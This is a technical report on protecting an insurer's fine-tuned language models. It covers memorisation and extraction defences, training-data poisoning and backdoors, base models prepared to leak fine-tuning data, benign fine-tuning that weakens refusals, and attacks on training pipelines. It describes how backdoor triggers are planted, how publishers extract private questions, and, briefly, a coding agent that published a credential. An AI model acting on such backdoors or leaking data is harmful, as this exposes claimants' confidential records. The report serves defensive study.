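Rewriting deals with such details better. Zhao and colleagues told a language model to find details rare enough to identify a patient and replace them with plausible fictional ones. When the rewriting model was strong, models fine-tuned on the rewritten records leaked little, even about records repeated 64 times, and predicted new records almost as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. The method has no formal guarantee, and it puts false facts into the training data. One rewritten record, for example, shows the patient receiving a real cancer drug that the original never mentioned. If a provider hosts the rewriting model, the insurer must send that provider every original record.

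A team can have another model compare the originals with the rewrites and score the rewrites for privacy and quality. In the same study, the privacy scores closely tracked the leakage measured later (a correlation of 0.89), but the quality scores correlated negatively with the fine-tuned models' performance (−0.64). The team therefore still has to test whether the resulting model is useful.

Removing some personal details from the training data can also expose others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that models sometimes memorised further personal details after the researchers removed some from the training data. An insurer that removes one claimant's records and retrains its model may therefore expose another claimant's.

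### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated text helps because repetition makes a secret easier to extract. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and others found in 2022 that removing exact duplicates from pre-training data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

Exact deduplication removes only identical documents or passages. Fuzzy deduplication also looks for near-copies, as *FOLD* (2026) explains. Near-copies matter because a model can piece a passage together from them. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a model on ten copies of a passage. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the success of a membership test only from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Even a strict deduplicator that searches for identical runs of 50 tokens would miss changes like these.

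Ten letters to one claimant, with different dates and amounts, are near-copies of this kind. But the claimant's phone number may also appear in a medical report and an invoice that look nothing like the letters, and comparing documents would not catch that repetition. The insurer should count how often each phone number and policy number occurs across the whole training set. Even a number that occurs only once isn't safe, as the Enron experiment showed.

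### Filtering answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. An insurer could use one to block any answer containing a phone number from the training data, without retraining the model. A user might evade the filter by asking for the digits as words, and a diagnosis can be worded in so many ways that no list would cover them all.

Filters also leave the weights unchanged. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) describes them as masking memorisation without removing it. A departing engineer who copies the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters are still worth having against the clerk, who can reach the model only through the company's chat window.

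### Clipping gradients

At each training step, the software calculates how to change the model's weights to predict the current examples better. The change calculated for one example is its gradient. An example that is hard to predict, such as one with a random policy number, can have a very large gradient. Clipping shrinks any gradient larger than a chosen limit, so no single example can change the weights much in one step.

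Clipping barely reduces accuracy, but it only slows memorisation, because an example that appears fifty times still contributes fifty clipped updates in the same direction. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a low learning rate and early stopping weren't enough by themselves either. Goldfish loss, another simple technique, excludes a fixed selection of tokens from those the model learns to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that it gave little protection to the drug names they planted.

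### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. At ε = 5, a common setting in experiments, adding a claimant's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε (about 148) times its value without the record, plus δ, which is usually tiny.

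Che and colleagues show that how much protection a factor of 148 gives depends on how hard the secret is to guess. If an attacker would guess it with probability κ without the record, their chance of extracting it from the model is at most δ + e^ε·κ, where e^ε is the factor of 148. For a random six-digit claim number, one guess and a δ of 0.00001, the limit is 0.00001 + 148/1,000,000, or about 1 in 6,300. For a diagnosis that the attacker could guess one time in twenty, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

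The usual way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The software draws a random batch of *B* examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example. (Ordinary training needs only the average.)
3. It clips each gradient *g* to a maximum length *C*, by dividing *g* by the larger of 1 and ‖*g*‖/*C*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each coordinate, and divides by *B*.
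5. It updates the weights with this noisy average.

With *C* = 1, an example's gradient of length 8 shrinks to length 1, and the noise helps hide whether that example was in the batch. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so engineers use privacy accounting to calculate the total from σ, the dataset size, the batch size and the number of steps. They normally choose ε and δ first and use the accounting to find how much noise they need.

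Step 4 divides the noise by *B*, so larger batches reduce it. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the usefulness of models trained with DP-SGD depends on very large batches. This is a problem for an insurer with only a few thousand suitable examples.

### The experiment by Noor and colleagues

Noor and colleagues' test with planted email addresses and phone numbers also compared clipping with DP-SGD. It covered four models of one to two billion weights. The training data mixed 800 secrets, each repeated 1 to 50 times, with 75,000 ordinary examples. The team trained each model in three ways: normally, with clipping alone, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001.

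The table shows how many copies the team needed to extract at least half the secrets. It also shows how accurately the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Copies: normal | Copies: clipping | Copies: DP-SGD | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: clipping | Accuracy: DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
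| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone was unreliable. It delayed extraction from Llama considerably, but every secret was still extracted at 50 copies. With Gemma-3, clipping raised the share of secrets extracted at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

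With DP-SGD, the team extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. They also extracted nothing when they let each model answer ten times at random, or in further runs at ε = 3 and ε = 8. Zhao and colleagues found that DP-SGD at ε = 8 protected their drug names well even at 64 copies.

The loss of accuracy varied by task as well as by model. Llama's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell only from 89.9% to 77.8%, while VaultGemma's fell from 88.7% to 47.8%. Some of this loss may be avoidable. The team used batches of only 64 in this comparison. In separate runs with settings chosen for each model, Gemma-2 lost eight percentage points on the sentence task instead of thirteen, although Llama still lost 32.

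Differential privacy in pre-training protects only the pre-training data, so an insurer that fine-tunes such a model still has to protect its own data. VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in pre-training, and the team never extracted half of the model's secrets in the comparison. But when the team used ordinary fine-tuning with the settings chosen for performance, it extracted 96% of the secrets that appeared ten times.

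### Why the guarantee is weaker than the result

The guarantee at ε = 5 covers one training example, but most of the planted secrets appeared in several. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard conversion. For *k* copies, ε becomes *k*ε and δ becomes δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The limit weakens quickly when a record is repeated. If the six-digit claim number appears once, an attacker has at most a 0.016% chance of extracting it with one guess. Two copies raise the limit to about 2.4%, and three raise it above 100%, where it no longer offers any protection. At 50 copies, ε is 250. Researchers have found tighter formulas for repeated records, but Che and colleagues' exact limit on memorisation is also practically 100% at 50 copies.

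So the mathematical guarantee provides almost no assurance for the secrets repeated 50 times, although the attacks extracted none of them. These results are consistent because the guarantee has to hold against every possible attacker, including one who knows all the other training records and sees every update to the weights. The experiment covered only two simple attacks on the finished models. It also included only 240 attempts per model at 50 copies, too few to rule out a true extraction rate of about 1%.

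The insurer also cannot assume that its own model will resist extraction as well at the same ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data with the same ε and δ, but with different training settings, leaked very different amounts. Settings that made a model more useful often made it leak more. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of extraction tests as well as the value of ε.

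### Privacy for each person

The remedy for repetition is to define the guarantee so that *D* and *D*′ differ in all of one person's records. Chua and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The simpler method caps the number of records from each person and adds enough noise to hide the influence of that many records. The other changes DP-SGD so that each batch is made up of people rather than records. The software averages the gradients from several of a person's records and clips the average, so someone with 500 letters has no more influence on a step than someone with one. The second method usually gave slightly better models, but engineers must change how the training software loads data.

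Model quality drops substantially in either case. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Enron emails and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word. Perplexity was about 19 without privacy protection. With the second method, it was 28 at ε = 8 and 33 at ε = 1. The drop in quality could be smaller or larger on a newer model.

The insurer must also decide which records belong to which person. The Enron experiment grouped emails by sender, so it didn't fully protect somebody whose phone number appeared in other people's emails. If the insurer groups files by claimant, the details of a witness who appears in five claimants' files are still in the training data five times.

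Reviewers should check how much text a quoted ε covers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes units of 512 tokens, 1,024 tokens and a whole document. If the unit is 512 tokens, a medical report of 3,000 tokens spans six units. At ε = 5 per unit, the simple conversion, which multiplies ε by the number of units, gives ε = 30 for the whole report.

### Two methods aimed at memorised text

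DP-SGD adds noise to everything a model learns, including the letter format the insurer wants it to learn. Two methods published in 2026 try to suppress only what a model learned from particular records. Both divide the training data in half and train a model on each half. A format common to all the letters appears in both halves, but a claimant's phone number should appear in only one.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) describes a method that uses two fine-tuned models to write each answer. For every new token, the method keeps the ten most influential changes that fine-tuning made to each model's scores for possible tokens and resets the rest to match the base model. It then combines the two models by taking the lower score for each token. If only one model has memorised a phone number, the other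 doesn't give its digits unusually high scores, so the combined scores aren't unusually high either.

There is a proven limit on how far the combined preferences can exceed those of either adjusted model, one of which was not trained on the secret. The limit was 0.4% or less for 99% of the prompts measured. Converting preferences into probabilities introduces another factor, which is expected to be small for most prompts.

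To test the method, they trained models for 50 epochs, long enough to force heavy memorisation. Given the owner's name, they recovered 73% of ten-digit identity numbers from an unprotected model but less than 0.1% from the combined model. The combined model predicted new text at least as well as a model trained on one half of the data. It still memorised some of its training data. An attacker given the beginning of a mathematical abstract from that data could predict the next token 46% of the time, compared with 84% for an unprotected model and 38% for unseen abstracts.

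Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' method, TRAP, applies the comparison during training. They first train a reference model on one half of the data. While training the second model on the other half, they penalise it whenever it predicts a token too much better than the reference does. For each token, the model minimises

−log *p* + *w* · max(0, log *p* − log *p*ᵣ − *t*)

where *p* and *p*ᵣ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference assign to the correct token, *t* is the lead allowed and *w* is the strength of the penalty. With *w* = 1, the model stops learning a token once its lead exceeds *t*. Nobody has to label the sensitive details in advance.

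On student essays and medical cases, TRAP removed most of the measured memorisation with little loss of performance. DP-SGD removed it too, but the model lost most of its gains from fine-tuning. Clipping barely reduced memorisation. TRAP also worked on 20 random numbers hidden among 2,000 easier examples, which early stopping had failed to protect. But the comparison relied on memorisation scores, which Noor and colleagues found poorly predict what an attacker can extract. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call TRAP an empirical defence and haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

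### What each method promises

| Method | What it limits | Main condition | If someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD for each record | The effect of one record, whatever the attack | The secret appears in one record | The limit still holds |
| DP-SGD for each person | The effect of all one person's records | Every record is grouped under the right person | The limit still holds |
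| Segal and colleagues' combined model | How far its preferences can exceed those of a model that never saw the secret | The secret appears in only one half | No protection: each half's model has memorised its own data |
| TRAP | Nothing formally; it reduced memorisation in tests | The secret appears in only one half | The reduction remains, but the unprotected reference model must be deleted |

Segal and colleagues' method therefore suits a model that stays on a well-guarded server and answers questions from clerks. It would not protect against the departing engineer, who could query either half's model directly. It also has to run three models for every answer.

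Both new methods depend on how the team divides the data. If a claimant's letters are in both halves, both models may memorise her phone number, and comparing the models won't reveal this. The insurer should put all of a claimant's files in the same half and then search for phone numbers and policy numbers that still appear in both halves.

Only differential privacy offers a guarantee against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and when people have many records, it has to apply to each person rather than to each record. Before choosing it, the insurer should train a trial model with it and compare the output with the base model's. If the noise cancels most of the benefit of fine-tuning, the insurer would do better to keep the confidential files out of training and use retrieval instead.

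## Whether training data and base models can be trusted

Defences against extraction help much less if an outsider wrote some of the training examples to change the model's behaviour, or if the base model's publisher prepared it to leak the confidential data it is later trained on.

Poisoned training examples may make a model worse in general or create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a repair shop might poison an insurer's training data so that the model approves any invoice containing the phrase "as per our usual arrangement". The model would treat every other invoice normally, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably notice nothing.

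### Who can add examples

A training example usually has two parts, an input and the answer the model should learn to give. To plant its backdoor directly, the repair shop needs examples that pair its phrase with an approval, but it writes only the invoices. Customers who write support tickets also control only the inputs. A contractor who labels invoices controls the answers. An employee with write access to the training store can change both parts, as can an outside supplier that sells the company a finished dataset. If the company trains on its chat logs, users write the inputs and the previous model writes the answers.

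Publishers train base models largely on text from the public web, so the people who write that text also contribute to the models. Souly, Rando and colleagues, whose poisoning experiments appear below, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over twenty times as much as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each consisting of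 ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked, even when the team increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, behaved similarly. The poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

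These results undermine safety margins stated as percentages. If the insurer allows unverified records to make up 0.5% of its training data, a set of 50,000 can contain 250 of them and a set of 500,000 can contain 2,500, although an attacker may need no more in the larger set than in the smaller one. A cap on the number of records from each contributor is more useful, provided that an attacker can't get around it by registering as several repair shops.

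*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) shows that about 50 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. Each example was a harmful request with an arbitrary word added at the end, answered only with "Sure". The fine-tuned Llama models then gave harmful answers to new requests ending with that word in up to about 80% of cases. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models with one and eight billion weights. GPT-3.5 usually wrote "Sure" and stopped. A filter that looked for harmful answers in the training data would have found none, although the requests would look out of place in a dataset of insurance claims, for example.

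### When the share matters after all

Two studies from 2026 show that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always small and fixed. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a particular target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it, then trained other models on the rest. Those models often named the target when asked for their favourite religion, person or country. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

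Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

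The likely reason is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can attribute the German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

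*L* is the fraction of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* are how much evidence training needs to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean lists added. The formula is only a hypothesis about the mechanism and doesn't explain why very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data.

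The insurer's data could have the same structure. One shop's invoices might all carry its letterhead, while thousands of similar invoices from other shops lack it.

| Experiment | Behaviour planted | Effect of adding clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, or answers to harmful requests | Little |
| Tan and colleagues | Answers to harmful requests | Little, up to 10,000 examples in total |
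| Draganov and colleagues | Liking for a target | Weakened it |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answers in German | Strengthened it if the clean data was similar |

A repair shop would probably most want to raise the model's estimate of a fair price slightly, and none of these experiments tested that. The insurer therefore can't use the table to determine a safe number of records.

Limiting the percentage of corrupted training data is still useful against general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with varying amounts of corruption. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A 1% limit on badly scanned documents may therefore be sensible, even though the same limit would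 give little protection against a backdoor.

### Base models prepared to leak

The publisher of a base model can also prepare it to reveal the data that other organisations later use for fine-tuning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, demonstrated the attack by playing the parts of both publisher and customer:

1. The publisher trains the model to obey a secret instruction that names an opening word. The model must repeat a question from its training data that begins with that word, or say that it saw none.
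2. The publisher releases the model, which does as well as before on general tests.
3. A company fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers.
4. The publisher sends the secret instruction to the company's model with one common opening word after another, and collects the replies.

The model now repeats the company's questions instead of the publisher's. The attack relies on a common setting in fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. This puts the private questions into the weights, and the publisher can extract them with the secret instruction. If each of an insurer's questions contains a claim file and each answer is a repair code, nearly all the confidential text is in the questions, even though the insurer might think of the answers as the sensitive part.

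To carry out this attack, the publisher needs full control of the base model before release, but afterwards only has to send prompts to the company's model and read the replies. In the most successful realistic test, Zhang and colleagues recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. When they knew all the opening words in advance, they recovered 94.9%. They collected 2,000 replies for each opening word, so limiting the number of queries should make the attack much slower.

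The team also tried several defences. In one, a company asks the model to repeat its training questions and checks whether it does so unusually well. This test exposed a model whose secret instruction was in plain English, even when the tester worded the request differently, but it failed when the secret instruction began with the nonsense phrase "abc ijk xyz". Fine-tuning for more epochs could make the leak worse. Differential privacy reduced the leak but made the model substantially less useful.

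A later test recovered far less. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), Furukawa and Oprea repeated the publisher's attack with mathematics and programming questions and recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of them nearly word for word. In four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the prepared base model leaked less than an ordinary one. Both teams trained on the questions as well as the answers, so that setting can't explain the gap, but they used different data and measures of success. The 76.3% rate is possible, but the insurer should not expect it.

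Furukawa and Oprea also found that an outside contributor can increase leakage without tampering with the base model. Their attacker submitted ordinary questions with answers and, for each question, a second example in which a request such as "Please provide a question about linear algebra" received that question as its answer. This taught the model to produce training questions on request, including other contributors' questions. With 100 such examples among 5,140, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. Training only on the answers reduced leakage, but the poisoned examples still increased it in most cases.

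### How harmless training weakens safeguards

A base model can also lose its safeguards without being attacked. Publishers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 Qi and others reported that fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even when the new data was harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues measured this effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). In 84 of the fine-tuned versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

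The type of training data strongly affected how often a model answered harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 0.7% of them before training, and between 34% and 59% after an adapter was trained on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks. After the same amount of training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, it answered at most 1.4%. But training on mathematics weakened the refusals of another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the result by as much as 26 points, so a team should test every version it might release and not rely on an earlier run.

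The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds of request as well as before. At the last token before the answer, where the model starts to refuse or comply, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened. This suggests that repairs should focus on the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

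Other studies differ on which training data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, the same Llama model complied with between 33% and 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base models, while three others were less safe. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that legal and cybersecurity data made models easier to attack, while general harmless data raised the success rate of attacks by at most 2.5 percentage points. An insurer that trains on legal letters and medical reports can't predict the effect on its model's safety from these studies and has to measure it.

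The harmful requests in such tests often concern crimes like bank robbery, which a claims clerk is unlikely to ask about. The insurer should add requests that would matter in its own offices, such as one for a colleague's medical history.

Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's resistance to planted instructions, such as a hidden line in a claimant's letter. Ordinary training examples reward the model for following instructions and seldom contain one that it should ignore. The largest measured drop, however, followed training on cybersecurity material, some of it malicious. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) scored seven models before and after this training, from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Llama 3.1 8B's score on planted instructions fell from 0.95 to 0.15, and the other six models' scores also fell sharply. An attacker can cause the same weakness deliberately by poisoning the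 fine-tuning data. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), models fine-tuned on poisoned data obeyed planted instructions that carried a trigger, even after training designed to make them prioritize the user's own instruction.

### Records, write access and sample reviews

Provenance records show who supplied each example, so the insurer can enforce a cap on each contributor. They don't reveal poison, but if the insurer later catches a repair shop cheating, it can find all the shop's invoices and retrain without them. Each record should state separately who wrote the input and who wrote the answer, since these are often different people.

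Restricting write access keeps most employees and contractors from altering examples, and requiring a second person to approve changes to answers makes it harder for an insider to act alone. These controls can't stop claimants and repair shops from writing misleading text, but the insurer can keep them from controlling both the input and the answer in an example. For instance, it could take the repair costs in its training data from its own assessors and use the shops' invoices only as inputs. Furukawa and Oprea tested a similar restriction. When their attacker could write only prompts and a model wrote the replies, recovery fell from 8.4% to 3.5%, still above the 2.4% without poisoning.

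Reviewing a sample of the data by hand can easily miss poisoned records. Suppose that 50 of the insurer's 50,000 records are poisoned and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned record has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the reviewer sees none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 2,900 records, and would still need to recognise it as poisoned.

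Poisoned data may be impossible to recognise. The best automatic filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and most of the other filters caught none. Draganov and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the poisoned examples, and it found at most 6% of them even with a full description of the attack, including its target. Having another model reword every answer usually weakened the attack but did not stop it. The same kinds of filter worked well on cruder attacks, removing every example that contained the odd trigger word "BadMagick". They are therefore worth running, even though a skilled attacker could avoid them.

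Clarke and colleagues found that their poisoned lists had no effect until they added clean ones, so a team that tests each new batch of data separately can miss the poisoning. A trial run should therefore use the final model's full training mixture. The team could also remove features that identify a source, such as a shop's letterhead or a supplier's template, so that they can't serve as triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it.

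### What tests before and after training can show

A before-and-after test puts the same questions to the base model and the fine-tuned model. The insurer's test should cover the quality of claims work, refusals, planted instructions and leakage. This is a good way to find safeguards lost by accident, because the loss appears in answers to ordinary requests. If the base model answers 3 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 120, the team knows it has safeguards to repair. The base model's score also matters. Ministral-8B, one of the models Cao and colleagues tested, answered 24% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

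The same comparison is a poor way to find backdoors. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes poisoning 12 models with a budget of 1% of the fine-tuning data. Their scores on three standard tests of general ability differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point and at most 3.4, so a team that looked only at these scores would have released all 12.

Testers could search for a one-word trigger by adding each word from a list of 50,000 to a harmful request and checking whether the model complied. But a two-word trigger would require trying 2.5 billion combinations, and testers would also need to guess the hidden behaviour. Asking the model about itself is quicker but unreliable. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a planted liking for Ronald Reagan, a judge flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. The questioning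 worked much less well on models whose planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

If the base model already contained the backdoor, comparing the model before and after training can show no difference, which the team may find reassuring. Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor. In *MirageBackdoor* (2026), further training on 1,000 clean examples reduced a backdoor's success rate in a small model by less than two percentage points on average. Souly and colleagues found that much longer training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it.

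A clean test result is fairly strong evidence about refusals if the tests resemble what employees will ask. It is weak evidence about backdoors, for which the team has to rely more on knowing who supplied the data and the base model.

### Choosing a publisher

An insurer can reduce the risk from the base model by choosing a publisher that documents its training data and would lose a great deal if customers discovered a backdoor. The insurer should download the model directly from that publisher. Checking that the file is genuine protects against a copy that someone has tampered with, but not against a publisher that designed the original to leak data.

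The insurer should also consider whether the publisher could query the finished model. If only employees can use it, a publisher that wanted the claim files would need a stolen account or an accomplice, but anyone can query a public chatbot, including the publisher. Keeping the name of the base model secret would not help much, because Zhang and colleagues showed that a publisher can plant a second hidden response that lets it recognise models built on its base model. Before a public release, the insurer should at least confirm that its engineers trained the model only on the answers, and limit how many questions each visitor can ask.

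## How attackers reach the training pipeline, its storage and its providers

An attacker can reach an insurer's training data store or saved model weights without any knowledge of machine learning. Methods familiar to security teams, such as using a leaked password or tampering with a software package, can be enough.

### Open storage, leaked credentials and exposed machines

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that outsiders could download their models. In 2023, the security firm Wiz discovered that the link gave access to the whole storage account, and reported this in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The account contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also alter files, so an attacker could have replaced the models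 that other people were downloading. Microsoft cancelled the link within two days of hearing from Wiz. A reviewer who only clicked the link would have got the expected download and would not have seen that the link gave access to anything else.

A security incident at Together AI, which runs models for customers, affected some of the prompts those customers sent in June and July (Together AI, *Security event*, 2026). *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. An AI coding agent then published code on GitHub that included the repository's credential, a password or digital key that lets a program sign in, and an intruder used it to download the prompts. Together AI has since tightened its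 rules for coding agents, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026). Because the repository was a by-product of testing, a security team that listed only the training store and the finished model would have missed it.

Engineers often explore training data in notebooks, web pages where they write and run code. A notebook usually has the engineer's own access to the data, so anyone who can open it has that access too. In 2022 the security firm Aqua watched an attacker enter a decoy notebook that had no password and encrypt its files for ransom. Training clusters can also be open to outsiders. *ShadowRay* (Oligo Security, 2024) describes attacks on companies using Ray, a program that spreads training over many machines. Ray ran jobs for anyone who could connect to it, because its developers expected customers to keep it on a closed network. Many customers hadn't done so, and attackers could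 take database passwords and credentials for other AI services from those customers' machines. Ray's developers later released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster.

### A deployed model that could copy the others

Vertex AI is Google's service for training and running models. In 2024, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found two flaws in it, which Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes.

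The first flaw was in the default permissions of the special account that Vertex AI uses to run customers' own training code. The account could read, change and delete everything in the project's cloud storage and open all the tables in its main database service. The researchers submitted a training job whose code connected back to them, which let them use the account's permissions themselves. They needed only permission to create training jobs. At an insurer, a contractor who was allowed to start training jobs but not to open injury claims could have read all the claims this way.

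The second attack began with a harmless model:

1. The researchers exported the model and changed the software packaged with it, so that the software would connect back to them when it started.
2. They imported the altered model and deployed it. This gave them control of the account that ran it.
3. The account could look at other deployments but not change them. The researchers used it to find and download every other model deployed in the project.
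4. They also found the storage that held fine-tuned language models and copied the adapters, although Google's control panel had disabled the export button for those models.

The researchers attacked only their own test project. In a real attack, a criminal might put the altered model on a public site and wait for a company's data scientist to deploy it. The company could test the model's answers thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the harmful part would be in the packaging.

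Anyone who can read a weights file can steal it, yet administrators often grant read-only access because it seems safe. Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 also advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, and to keep test and production environments apart. An insurer could put its fraud adapter in a separate project, so that a bad model deployed by the marketing department would not share an account with it.

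In later research, Unit 42 showed how an attacker could use an AI agent running on Vertex AI to compromise a customer's whole cloud environment. Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts the service uses. It now recommends that customers replace the default account with one that has only the permissions it needs, according to Security Point Break (2026). If the insurer followed this advice, its motor-claims job would run under an account that can read only the motor claims.

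### Model files and packages that run an attacker's code

Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. A program that loads a pickle file runs those instructions before it can check the result. An attacker who can edit the file can therefore add one that sends the machine's credentials to an outside address.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack that combined this weakness with a predictable folder name. When a customer uploaded a model to Vertex AI without choosing a storage folder, Google's software generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a folder with that name existed, but not who owned it. Folder names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker could create the folder first and receive the customer's model. Vertex AI collected the model about 2.5 seconds after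 the upload. Before then, Hadad's program, which reacted in about 0.8 seconds, replaced the model with a malicious pickle file that ran when the customer deployed it.

The attack worked only if the customer had not already used the default folder in that region and the attacker knew the project ID, which is often public. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that the researchers saw no sign of real attackers using the flaw. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0 of its software in April 2026, but customers have to install it themselves. Choosing a folder explicitly also avoids the problem.

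A weights file cannot run code if its format holds only numbers, as safetensors does, though a model may still come with separate program files. Such a format would not have kept the uploaded model secret in Hadad's attack, because the customer's own software sent it to the attacker. If the model was an adapter trained on claim files, the attacker would have had a copy even if the swap had failed.

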